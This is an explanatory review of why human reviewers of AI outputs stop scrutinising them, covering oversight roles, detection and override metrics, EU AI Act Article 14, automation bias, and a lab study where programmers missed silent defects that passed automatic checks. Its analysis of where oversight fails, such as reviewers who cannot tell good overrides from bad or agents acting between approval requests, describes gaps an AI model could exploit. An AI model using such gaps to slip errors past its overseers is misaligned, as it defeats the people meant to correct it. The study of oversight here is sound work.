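# Why human reviewers of AI outputs disengage, and under what conditions

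## Who reviews AI outputs and what the job involves

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system produces, before or after it takes effect, and corrects, rejects or reports what is wrong. Lawmakers and researchers mostly call this human oversight. Organisations rely on it because nobody can test an AI system against every situation it will encounter, so some errors only show up in use. The safeguard depends on the reviewer's attention. Disengagement is the withdrawal of that attention while the review formally continues, as when a reviewer keeps opening outputs, commenting and signing without taking in what the outputs contain.

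According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), reviewers are typically either domain experts, who know the subject well enough to judge an output, or people specially trained to spot AI failures. Many of them also have other work to do.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed one group of reviewers, eight tutors on a university statistics course whose students discussed their exercises with an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors read anonymised logs of these chats, looked for undesirable behaviour by the assistant, and had to write feedback on at least five conversations a week.

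Review conditions are quite different for a programmer who works with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps. The agent stops to request permission, the programmer approves, and the agent continues until its next stop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the programmer has to get their own work done with the agent while judging whether its steps are safe.

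A more clerical example would be a benefits office where an AI system drafts letters to claimants from their files and a clerk must sign each letter before it goes out. The prose is nearly always fine, so the clerk mainly needs to check that the amount and the deadline match the file. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments on a similar task, in which participants had to validate information that an AI system had extracted.

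### The steps of a single review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again. For one reviewer and one output, it helps to split monitoring into two steps: noticing the output and choosing to read it properly.

**Noticing the output.** Reviewers first have to see the output. According to Gaube and colleagues, this fails when the relevant signs are hidden, arrive late or are scattered across several systems. However diligent they are, a tutor who reads five conversations won't see a problem in the sixth, and a reviewer may not see a coding agent delete a file between two requests for permission.

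**Deciding whether to look closely.** Reviewers are often barely aware of making this decision. They can't give every output the same care, and it may be sensible to pass quickly over a trivial one. Review suffers when they choose what to check by a poor indicator, such as a letter's fluent style, or stop choosing at all. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who have answered so many requests that they no longer pay close attention to what they approve. A reviewer who disengages at this step can skip all the later ones and still sign off on the output.

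**Gathering evidence.** The clerk opens the claimant's file, the programmer runs the code, and the tutor works through the exercise. Sometimes the reviewer can't get the evidence, or accepts a poor substitute for it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on separate parts of a program. This is superficial review, checking that takes effort but can't reveal the errors that matter.

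**Judging.** The reviewer now has to weigh the evidence. Gaube and colleagues note that how people do this depends on their prior beliefs, their experience and how serious they think a mistake would be. The clerk may notice that an amount looks odd but assume the system had a reason for it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which found that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

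A reviewer who finds an error must be able and willing to intervene. Gaube and colleagues separate the person's capability (authority, skill, willingness and a correct grasp of the situation) from the feasibility of the intervention, which includes its effort and cost. A clerk who spots a wrong amount but has no right to change it can only refuse to sign, and may have to justify each refusal to a manager with a backlog. Reviewers can also do harm by intervening, since they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

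A failure at any of these points can let a wrong output through. An error that gets through is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer was inattentive. The reviewer may have checked carefully without the file needed to catch the error, or may have noticed it but had no authority to act on it.

### Gates, switches and timing

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human roles in a decision process by whether the process can run without the person, which is separate from how well the person checks its outputs. They define a person as "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them from outside. Baum and Laux call the first role a gate and the second a switch.

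An influential scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 places approval and veto at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that this small step is a change in kind. When the reviewer does nothing, the output takes effect at level 6 but not at level 5.

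The clerk is a gate. If the rule changed so that letters went out at five o'clock unless the clerk stopped them, the clerk would be a switch. The programmer is a gate for the commands that need permission and at best a switch for everything the agent does in between. Baum and Laux accept such mixtures, and give the example of a car whose driver must confirm lane changes, can override the route, and cannot step in during emergency braking.

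Baum and Laux also distinguish people at a switch by when they review. In synchronous review, the person can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous review, the person reads the records afterwards and can only influence what the system does next. Synchronous review can still involve a delay. If a clerk checks the day's letters in one batch before any of them leaves, Baum and Laux call the review synchronous "with latency". Faas and colleagues class their tutors' work as asynchronous because students have already read a misleading explanation by the time a tutor finds it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, similarly list real-time monitoring, post-hoc auditing and steering as separate practices for AI agents.

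Baum and Laux add an anticipatory mode, in which people set limits on the system before it runs. They think this mode may still work where agents act too fast for anyone to follow. Nobody reads individual outputs in this mode, so inattentive readers are a problem only in the other modes.

An inattentive reviewer who must approve each output leaves a long run of approvals, while one who only steps in to stop or override the system leaves no record at all. The logs would look the same if the reviewer had been careful and found no errors.

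### Why routine approval is not oversight

Baum and Laux argue that a person who routinely clicks "approve" on every output provides no oversight, even though nothing happens without the click. They take an overseer to be someone who is systematically prepared for the task and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene where necessary, so that the risks from the AI system fall substantially. The routine approver does none of this and would approve the output whatever it said.

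When a reviewer with the power to stop a letter reads it, finds it sound and leaves it alone, the reviewer makes no causal difference to the letter. But the reviewer would have stopped a defective one, and Baum and Laux think much of effective oversight consists of this watchful inaction. Effectiveness therefore depends on what the reviewer would have done with a bad output, and we cannot learn that from the record of good ones.

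Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for the corrective role, so a clerk who reads every letter and holds back the bad ones fills two roles, as a component of the process and as its overseer. Mitchell and colleagues use the word more loosely and treat approval in the loop as a common form of oversight. The difference is largely verbal, since neither account treats signing an unread letter as oversight. Still, the stricter usage brings out a conflict of interest that the looser one can hide, because the same clerk is supposed to keep the letters moving and to stop the bad ones. Where no separate overseer is available, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent check at a higher level of the organisation, or designing the system to show where the reviewer's judgments depart from independent benchmarks. Both proposals come from a conceptual paper and are not supported by measurements.

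Moving the reviewer from gate to switch does not make the job easier, because a person at a switch has to keep watching a process in which they take no active part. Baum and Laux draw here on Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 essay on the "ironies of automation" that automation often leaves people with a harder task and less practice at it.

Reviewers' judgment may also depend on the machine they oversee. Baum and Laux call the relation between person and machine "complementary" if the person could in principle reach the same judgment by other means, and "hybrid" if the judgment depends on the machine's way of representing the case. Their example is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and whose sense of when an illness is taking a dangerous course has gradually come to match the system's predictions. Such a clinician may be fully attentive and still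 miss what the system misses.

### Detection, false alarms and overrides

Suppose the clerk reviews 100 letters, 20 of which contain an error, and changes or rejects every letter that seems wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | Clerk changes or rejects | Clerk accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right letters | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| All letters | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong, here 12 of 20, or 60 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer judges to be wrong, here 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. In the mammography example in the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, a false alarm is a report of cancer on a scan that contains none. The override rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the reviewer changes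 or rejects, here 20 of 100, or 20 per cent.

Of these, the override rate is the easiest to collect, because it needs only a count of what the reviewer did, but it is also the least informative. A colleague who rejects 20 letters at random has the same override rate as the clerk. On average, that colleague catches 4 of the 20 wrong letters and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones, so both other rates are 20 per cent. One in five of the letters the colleague accepts is still wrong, the same as before the review, compared with one in ten of those the clerk accepts.

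Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to analyse reviewing with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a detection rate mixes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is the person's readiness to report an error, given some evidence of one. The standard index of sensitivity is

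d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. For the clerk, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. For the colleague who rejects at random it is zero. A more hesitant clerk might catch only 8 of the wrong letters and reject 3 of the right ones. The override rate then drops from 20 to 11 per cent, yet d′ stays at about 1.53: this clerk sees just as much and reports less of it. A low override rate may thus reflect reluctance to object, or simply a system that makes few errors.

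All of this requires somebody to know which 20 letters are wrong. In daily work nobody does, unless the organisation plants known errors or has a second person check the same letters. Unfair outputs are even harder to identify because, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone must first choose the standard of fairness that defines an error.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European Union law requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page (text consolidated to 27 July 2026). Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

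The system has to reach the organisation that uses it, the deployer, in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
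- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

The Act describes automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. This description combines a habit, using the machine's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself, with its result, accepting a wrong output. For remote biometric identification, the Article also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. However, requiring two reviewers doesn't guarantee that both will check carefully. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case on paper, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

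Article 14 is more demanding than Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which concerns decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Baum and Laux observe that a perfunctory human check can satisfy Article 22, whereas effective oversight requires someone able and prepared to step in. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly describes effective oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

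The Article does little about attention. It requires the provider to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but a reviewer who is aware of it can still have only forty seconds per letter. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no figure for time or workload. Compliance will also be hard to test. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real reviewers, which are expensive.

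None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I.

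## What disengagement is and how it can be recognised

Recent papers use several terms for human review done without real scrutiny. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language-model applications, contrasts "ceremonial" review, in which someone merely signs off, with substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and reasoning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve human control but weaken it in practice. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated approval requests first make review reflexive, which may progress to "reviewer disengagement".

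Some of these names cover problems that need different remedies. A review can be ceremonial because the reviewer has stopped reading, or because managers ignore every objection. Disengagement is narrower. It occurs when the reviewer withdraws attention from the substance of the outputs while the review formally continues. The substance is whatever makes an output right or wrong for its purpose, such as the amount and the deadline in a benefits letter. A clerk who never had the claimant's file is not disengaged, because they were never able to give the substance their attention. Nor is a clerk who goes home early and leaves letters unsigned, because the review has visibly stopped.

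The definition leaves open whether the reviewer means to do it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person is effective at oversight if and only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that they can do something that makes a difference to the risk;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to choose the right action;
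- self-control, meaning that they can decide on that action and follow through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

Disengagement can stem from a lack of self-control or a lack of fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering. That person may lack self-control despite wanting to do the job well, while another reviewer may be able to concentrate but not care. Sterz and colleagues think either condition could also cover "learned carelessness", a term from Parasuraman and Manzey for what may develop when relying on a system has had no bad consequences for some time.

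### Automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of using a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence, overlaps with disengagement. Researchers can study how far the two overlap using an experimental task from a Berlin research group. Participants supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part fails, an automated aid offers a diagnosis, which participants can verify against the system's readings. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds. Verifying a diagnosis usually takes two to four particular readings, so the researchers can tell whether a participant looked at enough of them.

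*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that when the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants followed it in one earlier study and 75 per cent in another. These participants had generally not verified the diagnosis properly, and only a minority followed it after opening all the information they needed to check it.

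Manzey and colleagues conclude from their experiments that people can follow wrong advice in three ways. In the benefits office, one clerk might never open the claimant's file. A second might open it, see that the amount differs from the system's, and decide that the system must be right. A third might open the file and look at the amount without noticing that it differs.

A clerk who never opens an available file is disengaged, but one who reads it and then trusts the system over it is not, because that clerk considered the evidence and weighed it badly. Looking at the file without taking it in is also a lapse of attention, but it is much harder to detect because the computer records the same click as it would for a careful reader. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft although the feel of the aircraft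 contradicted it. We can't tell from that result alone whether the pilots discounted the feel or failed to notice it.

Reviewers also disengage without any special deference to machines. If a clerk would sign a colleague's letters unread as readily as the system's, automation explains little of the disengagement. One could test this by giving the same reviewer drafts from both people and the system, keeping the time available and the stakes the same.

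Automation researchers also use the term complacency for insufficient monitoring of an automated process. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This suggests that the person is often attending to other work, which may be sensible.

### Saving effort, lacking skill and lacking power

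Disengagement begins when a reviewer stops deciding which outputs deserve a close look, or decides on grounds unrelated to risk, such as how soon the working day ends. It would be odd to call a clerk disengaged for skimming ten routine letters in order to spend twenty minutes on one that demands a large repayment, because the clerk is still deciding which letters deserve a close look based on risk.

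Telling the two apart in practice requires a standard for how much checking would have been right. Without one, we can observe that a clerk hardly looked, but we can't yet criticise the clerk for it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to set such a standard for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model defines the best pattern of looking and assigns a penalty to the pattern each participant chose. By this measure, participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently. A benefits office would need a similar standard, even a rough one, based on how much harm a wrong letter does, how often one occurs and how long a check takes.

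A reviewer may also look carefully but miss errors because they lack the knowledge to recognise them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, proposes measuring competence by how many planted faults a reviewer catches without the AI's help. If a clerk finds 18 of 20 planted errors in such a test but only 6 of 20 similar ones in daily work, lack of skill can't explain the difference. Something about the daily work must be responsible, which could be inattention, haste or missing files.

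Lack of power is easier to separate from disengagement in principle. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where nobody considers the person's actions. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. A clerk who reads every letter and raises objections that never change the outcome is still fully engaged. If the clerk eventually stops reading because of this, as may well happen, powerlessness has caused the disengagement.

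### Two hard cases

A reviewer who approves every output unread is disengaged by the definition, even if the AI system is always right and no harm results. Nobody can calculate this reviewer's detection rate, because there are no errors to detect. The reviewer differs from a careful one only in how they would probably respond to a wrong output.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This rule doesn't cover a machine that makes no errors, and it applies only when the record is long enough. If one output in a thousand is wrong, a perfectly attentive reviewer of 100 outputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors and so having nothing to override.

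Inattention can be a failing even if the system turns out to make no errors. Nobody knows in advance that it will always be right, and that doubt is why the review exists. If the organisation did know, it should drop the review and stop asking for signatures.

The opposite case is a programmer who spends an hour on an agent's code, tidying variable names and rerunning a test that has already passed. The programmer is paying attention, but neither task could reveal a mistake in the logic. The review is superficial but not disengaged if the programmer sincerely believes that these checks would show whether the code is right. It is also disengaged if the programmer chose them because they are easy and look like work.

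An observer would see the same hour of activity either way, but the two cases need different remedies. Telling the sincere programmer to concentrate won't help, because they need to know what could be wrong with the code and how it would show.

### Interviews about everyday lapses

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) set out to observe how reviews of an AI agent's work fail. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight students and four working professionals, about times they had accepted an output without evaluating it carefully.

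Much of what the interviewees described was a deliberate choice to save effort. They checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. One had examined the system's work closely at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Some were well aware that they were being lax, and one called it a "discipline problem". Another said that when they were really busy, they might not even notice they were doing it. A third started verifying things again only after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

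The interviewees could also be busy without thinking. One described long exchanges with an AI system in which the user's only replies were "yes", "no" and demands to fix whatever had failed. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

These accounts show that the same person may skimp on checking on purpose in one situation and without noticing in another, but not how common either is. The interviewers read out a description of people who do little checking and asked whether it resonated, which makes agreement likely, and people can only report lapses they later noticed.

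### What 36 programmers did with faulty code

The main study took place in a laboratory, with 36 paid participants aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three, with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In each round the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect (it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the task's requirements) and one with a visible failure (it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem).

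Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their work had to pass the automatic checks before they could hand it over. Dissanayake and colleagues told them in advance that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the work met every requirement.

In one task, the code had to subtract each member's total refunds from their total charges. The silently defective version ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the result should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not.

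Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and a usable result. In 40 they examined a risk that arose from the task's own requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by another route, at least one by inspecting the code directly, bringing the total to 28, or 39 per cent of the 71 tasks.

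| Where the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed it by another route | 2 |

The boundaries between these rows are somewhat uncertain, because Dissanayake and colleagues had to infer what a participant was trying to find out from messages, test inputs and sometimes video. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material, and the two coders agreed on 75 per cent of that portion.

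Participants who missed a defect mostly felt sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 after successes and 4.12 after failures, a difference too small to help anyone decide which solutions to recheck. Time spent differed far more, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

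More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. The six beginners resolved about 17 per cent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 per cent and the seven advanced ones 57 per cent. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Disengagement or poorly aimed effort?

In 14 of the 43 failures, participants paid real attention to the substance but tested the wrong risk, misread the evidence or couldn't complete the repair.

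The six reviews that stopped at the required check look most like disengagement, but a participant may have stopped there because they thought a pass was sufficient. One said afterwards that they assumed the solution was correct when the test cases and the automatic check both passed. This was a poor inference, given what the researchers had told them about the checks, but it was still a belief about the evidence.

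The remaining 23 reviews had only generic checks, which may or may not reflect disengagement. A participant who asks the agent to "check" its own code may want to be finished, or may be unable to think of anything better. In total, disengagement could explain at most 29 of the 43 failures (about two thirds), and perhaps very few, so the study is stronger evidence of superficial review than of disengagement.

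The second round supports this reading to some extent. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had performed. Participants then added checks in about 91 per cent of silent-defect tasks, compared with 92 per cent before, but they resolved 51 per cent of the defects, up from 28 per cent. Their checks were more relevant and they interpreted the results better.

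One participant said the feedback suggested "there might be a trap" in the questions, and reported checking more thoroughly as a result. The improvement may therefore be partly due to renewed attention, but practice or having learned what sort of defect to expect may also have contributed. Another participant said the tasks felt low in stakes and didn't seem to deserve more effort, which is the same deliberate saving of effort described in the interviews.

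Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at what happened after a visible failure. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The natural interpretation is that a failure makes people more attentive and a single success leads them to disengage again.

However, this comparison is weak evidence. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round resolved 39 per cent of such defects. If an alerting effect had simply worn off, people should have returned to about that level, but 1 in 11 is far below it. Something else probably lowered the result, perhaps the particular people or chance. The difference did remain after an adjustment for how hard each task was. But the paper reports an overall rate of 40 per cent after a visible failure,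 or 14 of 35, while the successes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belonged to the group of 11, that group's rate would double to 2 in 11.

Manzey and colleagues found that failures of an automated aid had stronger effects than good experience with it. This fits the idea that a visible error prompts closer checking, but makes it less plausible that one correct output would cancel that effect. Dissanayake and colleagues call their own result suggestive.

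The experiment shows that people can be active and confident and still miss an error that a simple test would reveal. It doesn't provide a detection rate for programmers in general, since the rate ranged from 1 of 12 in the hardest task to 9 of 12 in the easiest. It also provides little evidence about what happens over weeks of routine work, because two thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, each session had only six tasks, and nobody would suffer from a mistake. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu complain more broadly in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that much of the empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

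### What override rates can and cannot show

Organisations can't code every review by hand, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, so they tend to look for simpler signs. The override rate is an obvious candidate. In an invented example, two reviewers each handle 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong, and each overrides 10.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
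| Wrong outputs caught | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Right outputs overridden | 0 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 20 |

Reviewer A has halved the number of errors. Reviewer B has removed none and has changed ten correct outputs, so as many as 30 could now be wrong. Someone who picked ten outputs blindly would catch no errors about 82 per cent of the time, so B's result is what one would expect from a reviewer who hadn't read anything, or equally from a diligent reviewer with a mistaken idea of what counts as an error.

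*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. In this example, the comparison doesn't distinguish the two reviewers, because both have an override rate that is half the error rate. It can identify a reviewer who never overrides the machine, but not one who overrides the wrong outputs.

Reading the overrides helps, because a colleague who rechecks the ten from each reviewer will find that all of A's were right and all of B's were wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues more generally that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and that organisations need to combine such figures with reviews of individual cases. Rechecking overrides takes little effort, but it can't reveal the errors that a reviewer accepted. Someone would have to go through the approvals to find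 those, and a random sample of 100 would contain about one error among A's and two among B's, far too few to tell the reviewers apart.

Besides sensitivity, d′, signal detection theory yields a measure of response bias. This is the criterion, c, the threshold of evidence at which a person reports an error:

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI system, can hide a shift in this threshold. The benefits clerk who caught 60 per cent of the wrong letters and objected to 10 per cent of the right ones has a c of 0.51. The more hesitant clerk has the same d′ but a c of 1.02.

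Disengagement can affect both d′ and c, so these measures don't neatly separate it from reluctance to object. If the first clerk reads half the letters as carefully as before and signs the rest unread, the clerk's hit and false-alarm rates both halve, to 30 and 5 per cent. Sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.53 to 1.12, but the criterion (c) also rises, to 1.08. On the criterion alone, a clerk who skips every other letter is hard to distinguish from one who reads them all and hesitates to object.

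### Time, self-report and gaze

Review time per item is most informative when it is very short. If reading a letter and its file takes a minute and the clerk signs after four seconds, the clerk hasn't compared them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, and monitoring the queue length. A longer review time is much weaker evidence, since the clerk may be careful, stuck, or talking to a colleague with the letter open on the screen.

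Time is a weaker sign of disengagement than the difference between 10.8 and 5.8 minutes in the programming study suggests. People who found a defect then had to repair it and test the repair, which probably accounts for some of the extra time. Differences between tasks can also affect time more than differences in care do. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the task where only one of 12 found the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the task where nine of 12 did. Ranking reviewers by time might therefore mainly identify those who had received the hard cases.

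Counting activity would be an even worse way to recognise disengagement, because software that flagged idle reviewers could flag the careful ones. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues think those who resolved it may have been reading or reasoning during the pauses.

Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness helped distinguish success from failure, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Confidence hardly distinguished the two. Sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a full point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they succeeded. Participants who generally gave high ratings were not reliably more thorough than those who gave low ones. These participants had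 nothing to lose by admitting a hasty check, whereas an employee might hesitate to do so.

Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Across all the silent-defect tasks, those who resolved the defect fixed their gaze fewer times per minute than those who did not, about 147 against 167. But the 16 people with one success and one failure fixed their gaze about seven more times per minute when they succeeded, so a threshold based on the pooled figures would have misjudged them. The heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish anything and showed only a gradual decline in arousal over the session, probably because people got used to the laboratory.

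More precise eye-tracking might show whether a clerk's eyes ever reached the amount in the file. A record of which files the clerk opened is easier to collect and gives much the same evidence, as the hidden readings do in the life-support task. Either method can prove that someone didn't look, but not that someone who looked took in what was there.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that an organisation places among the outputs to measure whether reviewers find it. It tests what a reviewer does with a wrong output more directly than the other signs do. It also works when the AI system makes almost no mistakes, because a reviewer who approves everything will approve the seeded error too. Some organisations may also hope that seeding errors keeps reviewers alert.

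The result depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants. Dissanayake and colleagues piloted their tasks but didn't foresee that some defects would be several times harder to find than others. If a benefits office plants only misspelt names, a clerk could score perfectly by reading each letter without ever opening a file, and would still miss every wrong amount.

Tests with few planted errors also give imprecise results. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 has a measured detection rate of 50 per cent, but the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 27 to 73 per cent. Twenty errors are enough to identify someone who catches none, but not to rank two ordinary reviewers or notice a modest decline from one month to the next. Reviewers who suspect a test may also look harder than usual, like the participant who expected a trap.

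A missed seed can also have several causes. If the clerk had the file and never opened it, the likely explanations are disengagement or a deliberate decision to save effort. If the clerk opened the file and still signed, automation bias, lack of skill or looking without seeing become more likely, and testing the clerk without the system's help can narrow these down. Some clerks will have noticed the error and signed anyway, and someone has to ask them to find this out. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends a further check that is also needed here, on whether the reviewer was in a position to change the outcome.

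## Willingness and opportunity as conditions of attention

Careful review requires both willingness and opportunity. Willingness is the motivation to put effort into a careful check. Opportunity is the time, information, access and authority needed to make the check and any correction. More of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Doubling the time a clerk has to check letters won't help if the clerk doesn't care about them, and a talk about responsibility won't help much if the clerk has only ten seconds per letter.

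### The MODE model

The idea comes from social psychology. In 1990 Russell Fazio proposed the MODE model, short for "motivation and opportunity as determinants", to explain when people act on their attitudes without thinking and when they stop to think. In this model, an attitude is a link in memory between an object and the person's evaluation of it. When the link is strong, seeing the object is enough to bring the evaluation to mind, as when a smoker sees a cigarette and immediately wants one.

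Fazio and Olson, in *The MODE model*, describe two ways in which an attitude can lead to behaviour. In the spontaneous process, the attitude affects how the person sees the object, and the person acts on that impression, possibly without noticing the attitude's influence. In the deliberative process, the person weighs the costs and benefits of the options. Deliberation takes effort, so it requires both motivation and opportunity, meaning enough time and mental resources. Fazio and Olson call opportunity a "gating mechanism" because motivation can change a judgment only if the person has the chance to deliberate.

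Olson and Fazio (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Attitudes*, work through the four combinations of motivation and opportunity. People with little motivation follow their attitude whether or not they have time to think. People with strong motivation but no opportunity also follow it, because they can't act on their wish to do better. Only people with both can set the attitude aside. Olson and Fazio count tiredness and distraction, as well as deadlines, among the things that reduce opportunity.

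They also define motivation broadly. The most basic motive is to be accurate, but people may also think hard because they want others to accept them or want to feel good about themselves, and those motives push them towards a particular conclusion. A clerk who wants to please a manager with a backlog may work hard to find reasons why an odd-looking amount is fine. Reviewers therefore need to be motivated specifically to find errors.

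Two theories of persuasion from the same period, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, similarly assume that people examine the arguments in a message when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise go by cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. Olson and Fazio also mention Arie Kruglanski's "fear of invalidity", the worry about being wrong that leads people to look for more evidence.

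### The department-store experiment

Sanbonmatsu and Fazio (1990), in *The Role of Attitudes in Memory-Based Decision Making*, varied both motivation and opportunity. Participants read statements about the departments of two stores and formed an overall impression of each. One store was better in general, but the other had the better camera department. Participants then imagined needing a camera and chose where to shop. Those who relied on their overall impressions would choose the generally better store, while those who made the effort to recall the details would choose the other.

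To raise motivation, the researchers led some participants to believe that they would have to explain their choice publicly and that it would be compared with other people's. To reduce opportunity, they put half the participants under time pressure. Participants tended to choose the store with the better cameras only when they had both motivation and time. If either was missing, they relied more on the overall impression.

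A clerk could judge a letter by a general impression of the AI system that wrote it. Just as a shopper might assume that a good store probably sells good cameras, the clerk might assume that this letter is probably fine because most of the others have been. Jones and Fazio, in *Consumer Choice Behavior*, add that stored impressions matter most for routine, inexpensive purchases and for decisions under time pressure, both of which resemble signing the eightieth letter of the day.

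However, the participants were choosing from memory in an imaginary situation and were not looking for errors, whereas a clerk has the letter on the screen and can open the file.

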